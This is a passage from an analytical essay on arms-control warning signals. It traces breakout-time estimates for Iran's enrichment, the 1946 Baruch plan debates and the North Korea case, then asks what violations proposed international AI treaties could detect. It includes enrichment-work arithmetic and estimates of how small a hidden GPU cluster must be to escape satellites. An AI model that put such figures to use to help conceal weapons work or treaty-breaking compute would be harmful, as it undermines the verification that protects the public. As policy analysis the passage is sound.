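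Officials had more detailed models, and the result shifts with the assumptions. Leaving 0.4 per cent in the waste instead of 0.3 would cut the time to about ten and a half months. But the calculation shows why no single limit would have been enough. The same 5,060 machines would have needed five months with 740 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium in store, and ten days with 42 kilograms at 60 per cent.

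The deal also limited Iran's ability to add capacity. Iran had to store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring, replace broken machines with the same type, and avoid accumulating enriched uranium from its research on newer models. The IAEA would monitor rotors and bellows, which are essential centrifuge parts, for 20 years, and Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate for 25. A hidden plant would therefore have needed its own hidden supply of centrifuge parts and uranium. The deal required Iran to rebuild its reactor at Arak, which raised the breakout time for plutonium to at least four years, according to *Senate Testimony*, given in 2016 by Richard Nephew of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, a former member of the American negotiating team.

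The one-year breakout time was always temporary. In *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, which Brookings published when the deal was signed, Nephew claimed a breakout time of a year or more only for the first ten years. The Arms Control Association expected limits on advanced centrifuges to hold Iran's overall capacity steady from year 11 to year 13. After that, Iran could have shortened its breakout time without breaking any rule on centrifuge numbers.

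### Why negotiators wanted a year

Nephew called a long breakout time one of the most important criteria for the deal and a "measure of merit", although he granted that reasonable people could disagree about whether a breakout was a realistic risk. Nephew (2015) told the Senate that Iran would face a long path to a weapon and that others could detect it "almost as soon as it begins". This would give a president time to assess whether Iran was complying and decide what to do, including whether to use force.

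The case for a one-year breakout time therefore depended as much on inspection as on centrifuge limits. Nephew argued in 2016 that enhanced monitoring would leave the United States nearly all of that year to respond.

A search found no published calculation showing that a response would take 12 months rather than 9 or 18. The negotiators also had to settle on a number of centrifuges that Iran would accept, and the JCPOA describes its limits as "mutually determined parameters". A year was several times the existing breakout time of two to three months and was easy to explain to the public, but neither fact shows that it was long enough for a response.

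Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, an opinion article written during the talks, argued that officials would first have to validate any sign of a violation, and that a year might be too short to detect a breach and reverse it. Cochran had made a similar complaint about the IAEA's deadlines. The objection is stronger for a suspicious building or a disputed measurement than for an open takeover, in which the expulsion of inspectors would be obvious within a day. Governments could spend months arguing over ambiguous findings while the centrifuges kept running.

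The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* makes a different criticism, that people often quote breakout times without agreeing on what the term means or what the calculation assumes. The estimates also measure a country's capability, not its intentions, which the board in 1946 would have counted as an advantage. But a short breakout time does not by itself show that a government has decided to build a bomb, and the government may want that short time as a bargaining chip.

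### From a year to days

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond its limits. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank run by Albright, counts 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium as enough for one weapon. According to its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), by November 2021 Iran could have made that much from its uranium enriched to nearly 20 and 60 per cent, without using its much larger stock of low-enriched uranium.

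The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that a return to the letter of the deal would not provide nearly as much confidence as it once had, because Iran had recently made progress and appeared to disregard its commitments to the IAEA.

In 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in "about 12 days", down from about a year under the deal (Reuters, *Iran can make fissile material for a bomb 'in about 12 days'*). Breakout time then had little room to fall, but the danger could still grow, because a larger stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent increases the number of bombs Iran could make, even though it hardly speeds up the first. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024) found that Iran's potential output of weapon-grade uranium was still rising.

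The IAEA's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent was 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs (Associated Press, 2025). By the calculation above, enriching enough of it for ten bombs would take about 1,260 SWU, less than a quarter of the work needed to make material for one bomb from natural uranium.

American intelligence agencies thought in early 2025 that Iran would need three to six months to make the material and build a bomb, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. If enrichment took only days or weeks, building the device would take up most of that time. Inspectors would be much less likely to see this work, because it does not require a large plant full of declared uranium.

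In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade output at the three enrichment sites, according to the institute's assessment in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). American agencies then raised their estimate of the time Iran would need for a complete weapon to between nine months and a year. They had not changed it two months into the war that began in February 2026, partly because the United States had focused on conventional targets, according to Ynet's sources. The JCPOA's one-year standard covered only the time to produce the material for a bomb, while this estimate of about a year also includes building the bomb. It assumes that Iran can still use uranium on which its centrifuges have already done nearly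 all the enrichment work needed for weapon grade.

### A stock that inspectors cannot find

Inspectors have not verified the 60 per cent uranium since the strikes. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), in its June 2026 reports the IAEA could not give the size, location or chemical composition of Iran's enriched uranium stocks, or the condition of its centrifuges. The agency did identify a tunnel complex at Isfahan as a storage place for uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent.

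The IAEA believed about half of the 60 per cent stock was in the tunnels. The institute put 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan and perhaps 80 at Fordow, with the rest probably at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Most of the stock is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. A crew that reached them could move them without heavy transport. Intelligence agencies watching the site might notice a removal, but they cannot measure a cylinder's contents from above.

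Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Inspectors had reached 13 undamaged sites by November 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), but the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after 28 February 2026. In September it inspected the Bushehr power station, whose reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats of further attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also said it remained committed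 to resuming its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed.

Without this information, the breakout calculation can give almost any answer. Making a first bomb from 60 per cent uranium still takes about 126 SWU, but nobody outside Iran knows how many SWU its centrifuges can do in a year. If Iran has no working centrifuges, the time is however long it takes to build some. If it has 300 hidden machines of the kind in Miller's estimate, each doing 5 SWU a year, it needs about a month. With 100 machines, it needs about three months. Scaled down from Miller's figure for a larger plant, the floor space for 300 such machines would be roughly 150 square metres.

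The starting date is just as uncertain. During the JCPOA, a breakout would have begun with something inspectors could see, such as a broken seal or a change in the enrichment level. If the material is in an unknown place, a breakout could begin unnoticed, and other governments might learn of it after most of the time had passed. An estimate of one month would then describe how fast Iran could work but not how much warning they would get, though it could still help them plan for the worst case. Satellite images or intelligence might reveal the effort partway through.

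### The same number as in 1946

A search found no document that traces the Iran deal's year to the board's "year or more", so it is best not to assume that one came from the other. The board and the deal's negotiators were measuring different things, but both wanted other countries to have time to respond, and a year is a natural round number for that.

The board's year was the time a country would need to build an arsenal, while the JCPOA's was the time Iran would need to produce the material for one bomb. Iran also owned its plant at Natanz, and the deal allowed it to run, so the plant's existence was not a danger signal. Breaches of the deal's limits could serve as signals instead. Enriching to 5 per cent or bringing uranium into Fordow would have been a violation whatever the motive. But these signals were less striking than an illegal plant, and some breaches would have meant little.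 A stock of 301 kilograms, one more than the limit, would have broken the rule without noticeably changing the breakout time.

Lawful ownership also removes some of the delays that might have slowed a seizure under the 1946 plan. The Authority's foreign staff could have left a seized plant, but Iran already had its own operators. After a change such as a switch to highly enriched uranium, a gaseous diffusion plant typically takes months to reach full production, whereas Miller put the time for a centrifuge plant at hours.

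By the board's standard, the deal still gave far more than a year of warning. At the rate assumed earlier, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges would have needed over 20 years to make material for 20 bombs. With the stock Iran had accumulated by June 2025, the same machines could have made enough for ten bombs in a little over three months.

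## Whether warned governments act

Both of the board's security claims assume that governments will respond to a clear signal if they have enough time. Barnard and colleagues wrote that nations might act alone or together, but they specified no penalty and no procedure for choosing one. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a seizure would leave other nations time "to take all possible measures of defense", which could mean anything from rebuilding their own bombs to invading.

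The omission was deliberate. According to Wu's study for the U.S. Congress, Conant had told the board at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one member thought it would be presumptuous for technical consultants to advise on them. In discussions, the members expected a violation to lead to war. One of them imagined a ruler in "Ruritania" who sends soldiers to throw the Authority's staff out of a plant so he can remove the denaturant from its fuel. He needs about a year to produce a bomb. In the meantime, the other countries get no satisfactory answer about their inspectors, so they go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first.

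The board demanded "clear, simple, and vivid" signals to make governments more likely to act on a warning. This demand rested on the claim that a striking event will rouse voters and make it harder for a leader to wait. The board offered no evidence for this claim, and a vivid signal does not make a war less destructive or expensive.

### Baruch's fixed punishments

Baruch thought the American people should know how little a warning amounted to. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and asked nations to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

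- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one.

Baruch did not specify the penalties for atomic violations, though he suggested that individuals might stand trial, as Nazi leaders were then doing at Nuremberg. Deciding who would impose the penalties was harder, because under the UN Charter each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto enforcement. Baruch wanted no veto over the punishment of these violations.

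His main argument, as he told the Commission, was that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". He estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a working plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. In private he put the warning time at three months to a year, according to Wu, who could not trace the origin of the figure. He also argued that a veto would let a great power block its own punishment, and that governments that knew the penalty beforehand could not hope to talk their way out of it afterwards.

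Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed the idea when they met Baruch's team. Lilienthal conceded that the board's plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch went to President Truman, who approved the sanctions and the removal of the veto.

Acheson explained his objection at length that November to a colleague, Ross, whose notes survive as *Memorandum of Conversation*. Acheson said that no sheriff could enforce the law against a great power and that no sanction was automatic. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the world would split almost at once into two blocs, and the result would be war, with or without a treaty. He called the talk of enforcement "paper talk" and said that what mattered was whether governments would act. He still thought the plan needed an enforcement system, but that nobody should rely on it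 heavily.

This is a strong argument about the Soviet Union, which is the case Acheson had in mind. He dismissed small powers as "not our problem". The veto matters more against a small country, because the great powers could punish it without a world war unless one of them chose to protect it.

Baruch's proposal also reversed the earlier American position. Wu recounts that the United States had strongly supported the veto during the UN Charter negotiations because it would not let other countries order its forces into action. If the Council could vote for war against a violator without a veto, Congress might have refused to take part.

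The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted. In July 1946 Gromyko rejected any proposal that would undermine the unanimity of the permanent members on questions of peace and security. When the Commission adopted its report at the end of December, ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

By then the majority had begun to look for a way to avoid the veto. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* summarises its terms, which allowed that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the Charter, so that countries could respond without a Council vote. The Charter grants that right in the event of an "armed attack", so American negotiators suggested that the treaty might define the phrase to include some of the preparations for one. In practice this would have left individual governments to decide whether to respond, as the board's plan had done.

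On 22 June 1948 the Security Council voted nine to two to approve the majority's plan, but the Soviet Union's veto formally ended the effort. American officials had thought a Soviet vote in favour unlikely and saw the debate as a chance to publicise the Soviet refusal, according to their instructions in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative*.

A compromise on punishment probably would not have saved the plan. The dispute over the veto gave both governments a respectable reason to stop negotiating, but both had other reasons not to compromise. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology*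 that Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took up the problem while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a nuclear test ban. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Most experts were studying how a violator might avoid detection, and Iklé wanted them also to study how it might escape the penalty.

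A simple inequality captures the point. Let p be the chance that others detect a violation and r the chance, as the violator sees it, that they respond effectively once they have. The violator gains G if nobody responds and loses L if somebody does. Cheating is a bad bet when

p × r > G / (G + L)

Suppose the loss is twice the gain, so the right-hand side is one third. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a violator will be deterred only if it thinks a response is at least 67 per cent likely. If they catch every violation, 33 per cent is enough. Better detection therefore helps a great deal, but even perfect detection will not deter a violator that puts the chance of a response at 20 per cent.

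The size of the loss depends on the kind of response. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes two kinds of military response in Iklé's article. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than that, for example by starting an arms race that it will lose. Iklé doubted that restoration could deter much, because a cheat can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". Restoration alone makes L zero in the inequality, so p × r would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

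The strategic balance in the 1946 plan is mostly a restorative measure. If one country seizes the plants in its territory, the others take over the plants in theirs and catch up. A government that thinks like Iklé's cheat might try a seizure, since at worst it ends up level with the others. It would hesitate if it dreaded the race to rearm that Schelling described, or if it expected the war that the board had imagined for Ruritania. Both would be losses, but the plan did not promise that a seizure would lead to either.

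Iklé was also less hopeful than the board about public opinion. He agreed that evidence of a violation had to impress the public as authoritative and impartial, but he thought world opinion was weak, partly because "memory is so short". The injured country might also value other policies more than punishing a past violation. On this view, a vivid signal brings governments public support for a short time, and a patient violator can wait for that support to fade.

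Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more tools than Iklé had foreseen, including specialised inspection bodies and a Security Council that could act as a court of last resort. But a weakness of treaties with many members is that most of them may not feel threatened by a particular violation. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's breaches of the NPT, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

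### North Korea, 2002–2006

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The next year it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in changing the North Korean leaders' minds. In that first crisis, a clear signal did produce a response, and the freeze lasted eight years.

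The 1994 freeze on North Korea's plutonium program covered a small reactor at Yongbyon and about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about four Nagasaki-type bombs. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the following month the United States and its partners suspended the fuel oil shipments they had been providing in return for the freeze. In December North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and had restarted the reactor by the end of February. It tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

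These signals were unmistakable, since North Korea announced most of them itself. Their legal meaning was less clear, because the treaty allows members to withdraw on three months' notice and lawyers disputed whether North Korea had done so properly. Wu observes that leaving a treaty is as much a sovereign right as joining one, so the 1946 plan might have faced the same difficulty.

The warning lasted more than 45 months if it ended with the test, but it was much shorter for anyone who wanted to stop the programme by force. North Korea said in October 2003 that it had finished extracting plutonium from the rods, and American visitors found the storage pond empty in January 2004. Until some time in 2003, the material was in a known building. After that, bombing Yongbyon could have prevented further production but not destroyed plutonium whose location was unknown. The response window, the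 part of the warning time in which others can still act effectively, was therefore probably less than a year.

Acting during that window looked very risky. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, a city of about ten million people. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have one or two bombs from plutonium it had made before the freeze, and the United States was preparing to invade Iraq.

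The governments responding to the warning also disagreed. The IAEA's governing board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed the matter in April but took no action. China, which supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, opposed sanctions, and South Korea feared a war on its own territory. Instead, six governments, including North Korea's, began talks in August 2003. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its weapons, but the agreement soon broke down in disputes over its terms and over American financial measures.

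Five days after the 2006 test, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. This gives the board's psychological claim some support, because the Council agreed after an explosion but had not agreed after inspectors were expelled and a reactor was restarted. But by the time of the explosion, the capability that others feared already existed.

### Iran since 2019

Iran's breaches of the JCPOA were just as public, but governments disagreed about what they meant. The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the deal's limits in announced steps, starting in July 2019 with the limit on its stock of enriched uranium and the 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment. It argued that the deal entitled it to do so because the other side had stopped delivering the promised benefits. European governments rejected the argument but also blamed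 Washington. The dispute over who had broken the agreement first made it harder for the United States and Europe to respond together.

Sabotage came before open force. An explosion damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, gunmen killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that November, and a power failure disabled centrifuges at Natanz in April 2021. Iran blamed Israel for all three. Within days of the power failure, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which shortened the breakout time that the attack was meant to lengthen.

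On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The plant was also the first target in the Ruritania scenario, but there the Authority's member countries went to war together. Israel and the United States acted by themselves and without the Council. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb, so the two countries acted on the low threshold the 1946 board had set.

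The strikes came nearly six years after the first breaches, and by then Iran's breakout time had fallen to days or weeks. The reasons for the timing are debatable. The danger had grown, and the IAEA's finding provided a public justification. But attacking had also become less risky, because in 2024 Israel had badly weakened both Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed to retaliate on its behalf.

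The UN sanctions on Iran returned through a procedure that, like Baruch's plan, kept a veto from protecting a violator. Under the JCPOA, if a participant reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

Governments still had to decide to use the mechanism, which diplomats called snapback. The United States tried in August 2020, but nearly all the other Council members refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany waited until 28 August 2025 to use it, weeks before their right to do so expired. The sanctions took effect a month later. Russia and China declared the step invalid and said they would not be bound by it. Baruch's remedy thus worked legally,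 but enforcement depended on what each government chose to do, much as Acheson had predicted.

The strikes destroyed centrifuges, which delayed one route to a bomb. They also left the IAEA unable to monitor the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which made the next danger signal harder to detect. The war that began in February 2026 did not restore that monitoring.

| | North Korea, 2002–2006 | Iran, 2019–2026 |
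|---|---|---|
| Clarity of signal | Very clear: expelled inspectors, restarted reactor, withdrawal from the treaty | Clear breaches, but a dispute over whether the American exit excused them |
| Length of warning | 45 months to a test; probably under a year before the plutonium could be anywhere | Nearly six years from first breach to strikes |
| Cost of acting | Very high: artillery near Seoul and perhaps one or two bombs | High, but lower after 2024 |
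| Agreement among responders | Little until the test | Little throughout; Israel and the United States attacked without the Council |

### How far the cases bear on the 1946 design

The North Korean case is direct evidence against the assumption that governments will respond effectively if they have a clear signal and enough time. The ownership rule could hardly have made the signals of 2002 clearer. The serious drawbacks of acting and disagreement among the responding governments explain the outcome better, and the rule would have changed neither at that point.

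The plan's ownership rule might have made a difference earlier. North Korea built the Yongbyon reactor in the 1980s, and Iran's plant at Natanz was still under construction when an opposition group exposed it in August 2002. Building either one would have violated the rule, at a time when neither country had the material for a bomb and others could have acted at less risk. The argument over who broke the Iran deal first would also have mattered less, because a national enrichment plant would have been unlawful even if Washington had broken the deal.

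It is less certain whether governments would have used the extra time. Leaders can easily leave a danger that is years away to their successors, and in Iran's case the bombing came when little breakout time was left. Baruch proposed fixed penalties to prevent such delay. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran suggests that such penalties can formally take effect against a country that has no veto, if a government is willing to start the process.

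Neither country seized an international plant. A seizure would have given many governments an immediate grievance, because the seizing country would have expelled or held their citizens and taken property they owned in common. It would also have been more dramatic than breaching a limit on uranium, and the country could not have cited a treaty right to justify it. These differences make a response to a seizure more likely than a response was in 2003.

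The United States could tolerate a nuclear North Korea partly because it had thousands of warheads to deter an attack. Under the board's plan, nobody would have had a finished bomb, so other countries would have had a stronger reason to stop the first one. During the opening months, they could also have attacked the violator without fear of nuclear retaliation. But the plan placed plants in the major powers, and bombing a reactor in the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant war with one of the world's two strongest countries.

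## What could serve as a danger signal in an AI agreement

Several authors have proposed international agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems. To pass the board's test, such an agreement would need to prohibit an act that other countries can observe, whatever the act's purpose. The obvious candidate is a large training run, the long computation that creates an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Developers train models on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, connected into a cluster inside a data centre. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and authors often express the capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents.

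### One cluster, many uses

A cluster that has just trained a model can run it for customers the next day. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The ownership rule would have removed this difficulty for reactors and separation plants. The three designs below instead let countries and companies keep large clusters, but forbid certain uses or require owners to register them. Lawful clusters therefore raise the same false-alarm problem as lawful national plants.

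Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A training cluster is large, like a silo, and uses a lot of power, but like a fermenter it looks much the same from outside whatever it is computing.

### What satellites can and cannot show

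Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. They cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100s the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

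The 10,000 figure comes from only that one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they thought the largest would be difficult to hide.

Even a clear picture of a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so a government would learn as little from finding another as it would from finding a lawful uranium mine.

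Chip factories come closer to providing the danger signal the board described. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips. If an agreement put all such factories under monitoring, an unmonitored one would be an early and conspicuous violation. This signal would not cover the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

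### A monopoly on the strongest models

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes closest to the ownership rule. It proposes that a single international body have the exclusive right to train advanced AI. Training runs above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal anywhere else. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

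On paper, this gives as clear a signal as the 1946 plan did, because a government that carries out a forbidden training run cannot excuse it as commercial or scientific. But the monopoly covers only the activity, whereas the board's also covered the plant. Countries would still have data centres able to do the forbidden work, and a training run leaves little trace outside the building. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that member countries require cloud-computing companies, which already record how much computing their customers use, to prevent runs above the limit. Other governments would then have to check that each country was enforcing the rule on its own companies. That may be enough to catch a firm that breaks the law, but it offers little protection against a government that tells its cloud companies to allow forbidden runs.

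A more recent version of the idea weakens the signal. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) says that members should ban all frontier training outside a joint project. But its draft treaty text allows members to exceed 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The violation would then be exceeding that limit without approval. Inspectors at the approved runs would have to judge what a model is learning, which is much harder than counting operations.

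### Limits on runs and on clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits on both training and hardware:

- The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
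- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need a report in advance, including the code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents may exist only at registered, monitored sites.

The last rule provides the best danger signal in any of the three designs, because it concerns a physical object. An inspector who walks into an unregistered building and finds three servers with eight H100s each has found a violation, without needing to know what they were computing. The rule also supports the limits on training, since by the draft's calculation 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

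However, a cluster of 16 chips is far too small for satellites to detect. A cluster of 1,000 could pass the 10^24 limit in about 12 days, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could reliably find even one of that size. They would rely on sales records, interviews, whistleblowers and inspections as well as satellites. As with a centrifuge hall, the rule does little to help inspectors find a hidden cluster, though it makes the violation clear once they do.

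An unregistered cluster could also have an innocent explanation. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. A professor who forgot to register it would have broken the rule. Such mistakes would be most common at the start. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster, but its timetable allows about two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips, and many of the owners who registered late during that time would be honest.

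The draft uses a legal presumption to deal with innocent explanations for training runs. Unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Like the board's claim about national mines, this settles the legal argument about motive, but other governments must still decide how alarmed to be. A run above 10^24 FLOP is a violation only if the draft's technical body has not authorised it, and that body may approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

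Inspectors at registered sites would have to tell training apart from the lawful running of existing models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe one method. A data centre logs its work, inspectors repeat a sample of it on computers that both sides trust, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Power use alone would probably not distinguish training from running a model if a government were trying to deceive inspectors. Slowing the connections between groups of chips is more promising, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. Scher and Thiergart still judged the task difficult, and most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development.

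As a cruder fallback, the MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot establish. A chip running when it should be off is a much clearer signal than a suspicious pattern of network traffic.

For sites that nobody has registered, the draft provides challenge inspections, with access required within 24 hours. Every member of an executive council must consent to an inspection. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, much as a great power could have used the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. A country would break the agreement if it refused entry after the council had consented, but withholding its own consent would only look suspicious. Both countries would also keep watching each other with their own intelligence agencies.

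### Secrecy as the violation

Daley's reference case, an imagined agreement he uses to test the problem, would require less. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other side monitor it, but neither would have to stop training anything. The violation would be an undeclared run. The purpose is to keep either side from being surprised, which Daley assumes both want. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to join.

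Since large runs remain legal, only the failure to declare one would be a danger signal, as with Iraq's enrichment under the NPT. A government caught with an undeclared run could blame a clerical error, or say that it had counted the operations differently or that the run had grown beyond its planned size. It might also have kept quiet to protect a commercial or military secret. The harder it is to declare a run without exposing such secrets, the weaker the evidence a missing declaration provides that the run is dangerous.

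| Design | What triggers the alarm | What outsiders can see | What needs inspectors or records | Innocent explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues: one project | A run above the limit anywhere else | Large data centres, but not what they compute | Size of runs, from cloud companies' records | An illegal run for ordinary business |
| Scher and colleagues: limit on clusters | An unregistered cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Mostly sites of about 10,000 or more | A visit to the building | An owner who failed to register |
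| Scher and colleagues: limits on training | An unauthorised run above the limits | As for the single project | Logs, network limits, repeated samples of work | A miscounted or harmless run |
| Daley: declaration | An undeclared run above the agreed size | As for the single project | Chip logs and the list of declarations | An error, or a wish to protect secrets |

### When size stops measuring danger

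All three designs use the amount of computing as a stand-in for danger, but better algorithms make it a less reliable one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. After two years at that rate, a lawful training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would once have taken 9 × 10^24, without triggering an alarm. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

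Hausenloy and colleagues reply that their consortium should lower its limit over time. This would keep the limit in step with the danger, but it would make violations harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the limit falls, the search for hidden sites fails before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites. Each reduction would also put some honest operators in violation until they had time to comply.

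Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient. They would also test lawfully trained models to see whether progress was continuing anyway, and let the head of the technical body immediately tighten the limits for up to 30 days. The research ban itself provides a poor danger signal. They estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview, but acknowledge that a small project might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The best evidence might come from registered sites, where inspectors would check each monitored run against a list of approved techniques. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

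Computing spent on running a model causes a different problem. Daley notes that letting a model reason for longer can give it new abilities without a new training run. Scher and colleagues accept that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They thought this tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old, and models have improved considerably. Once models can contribute much, they say, an agreement would also need more invasive measures to control how people run them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous, governments would have to watch very small amounts of computing.

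Small clusters in different places can also work together on one training run. The MIRI draft therefore counts chips networked to work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into training methods that would escape monitoring in this way. Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards, partly because a search for large buildings could miss such a run.

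### What inspectors would learn

Inspectors in the Authority's own plants would have worked for the owner, but those in an AI data centre would be foreigners working around someone else's secrets. To check that a run stayed below a limit, Daley writes, they might ask how many chips a site has, how it connects them, how busy they are and what they are working on. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces.

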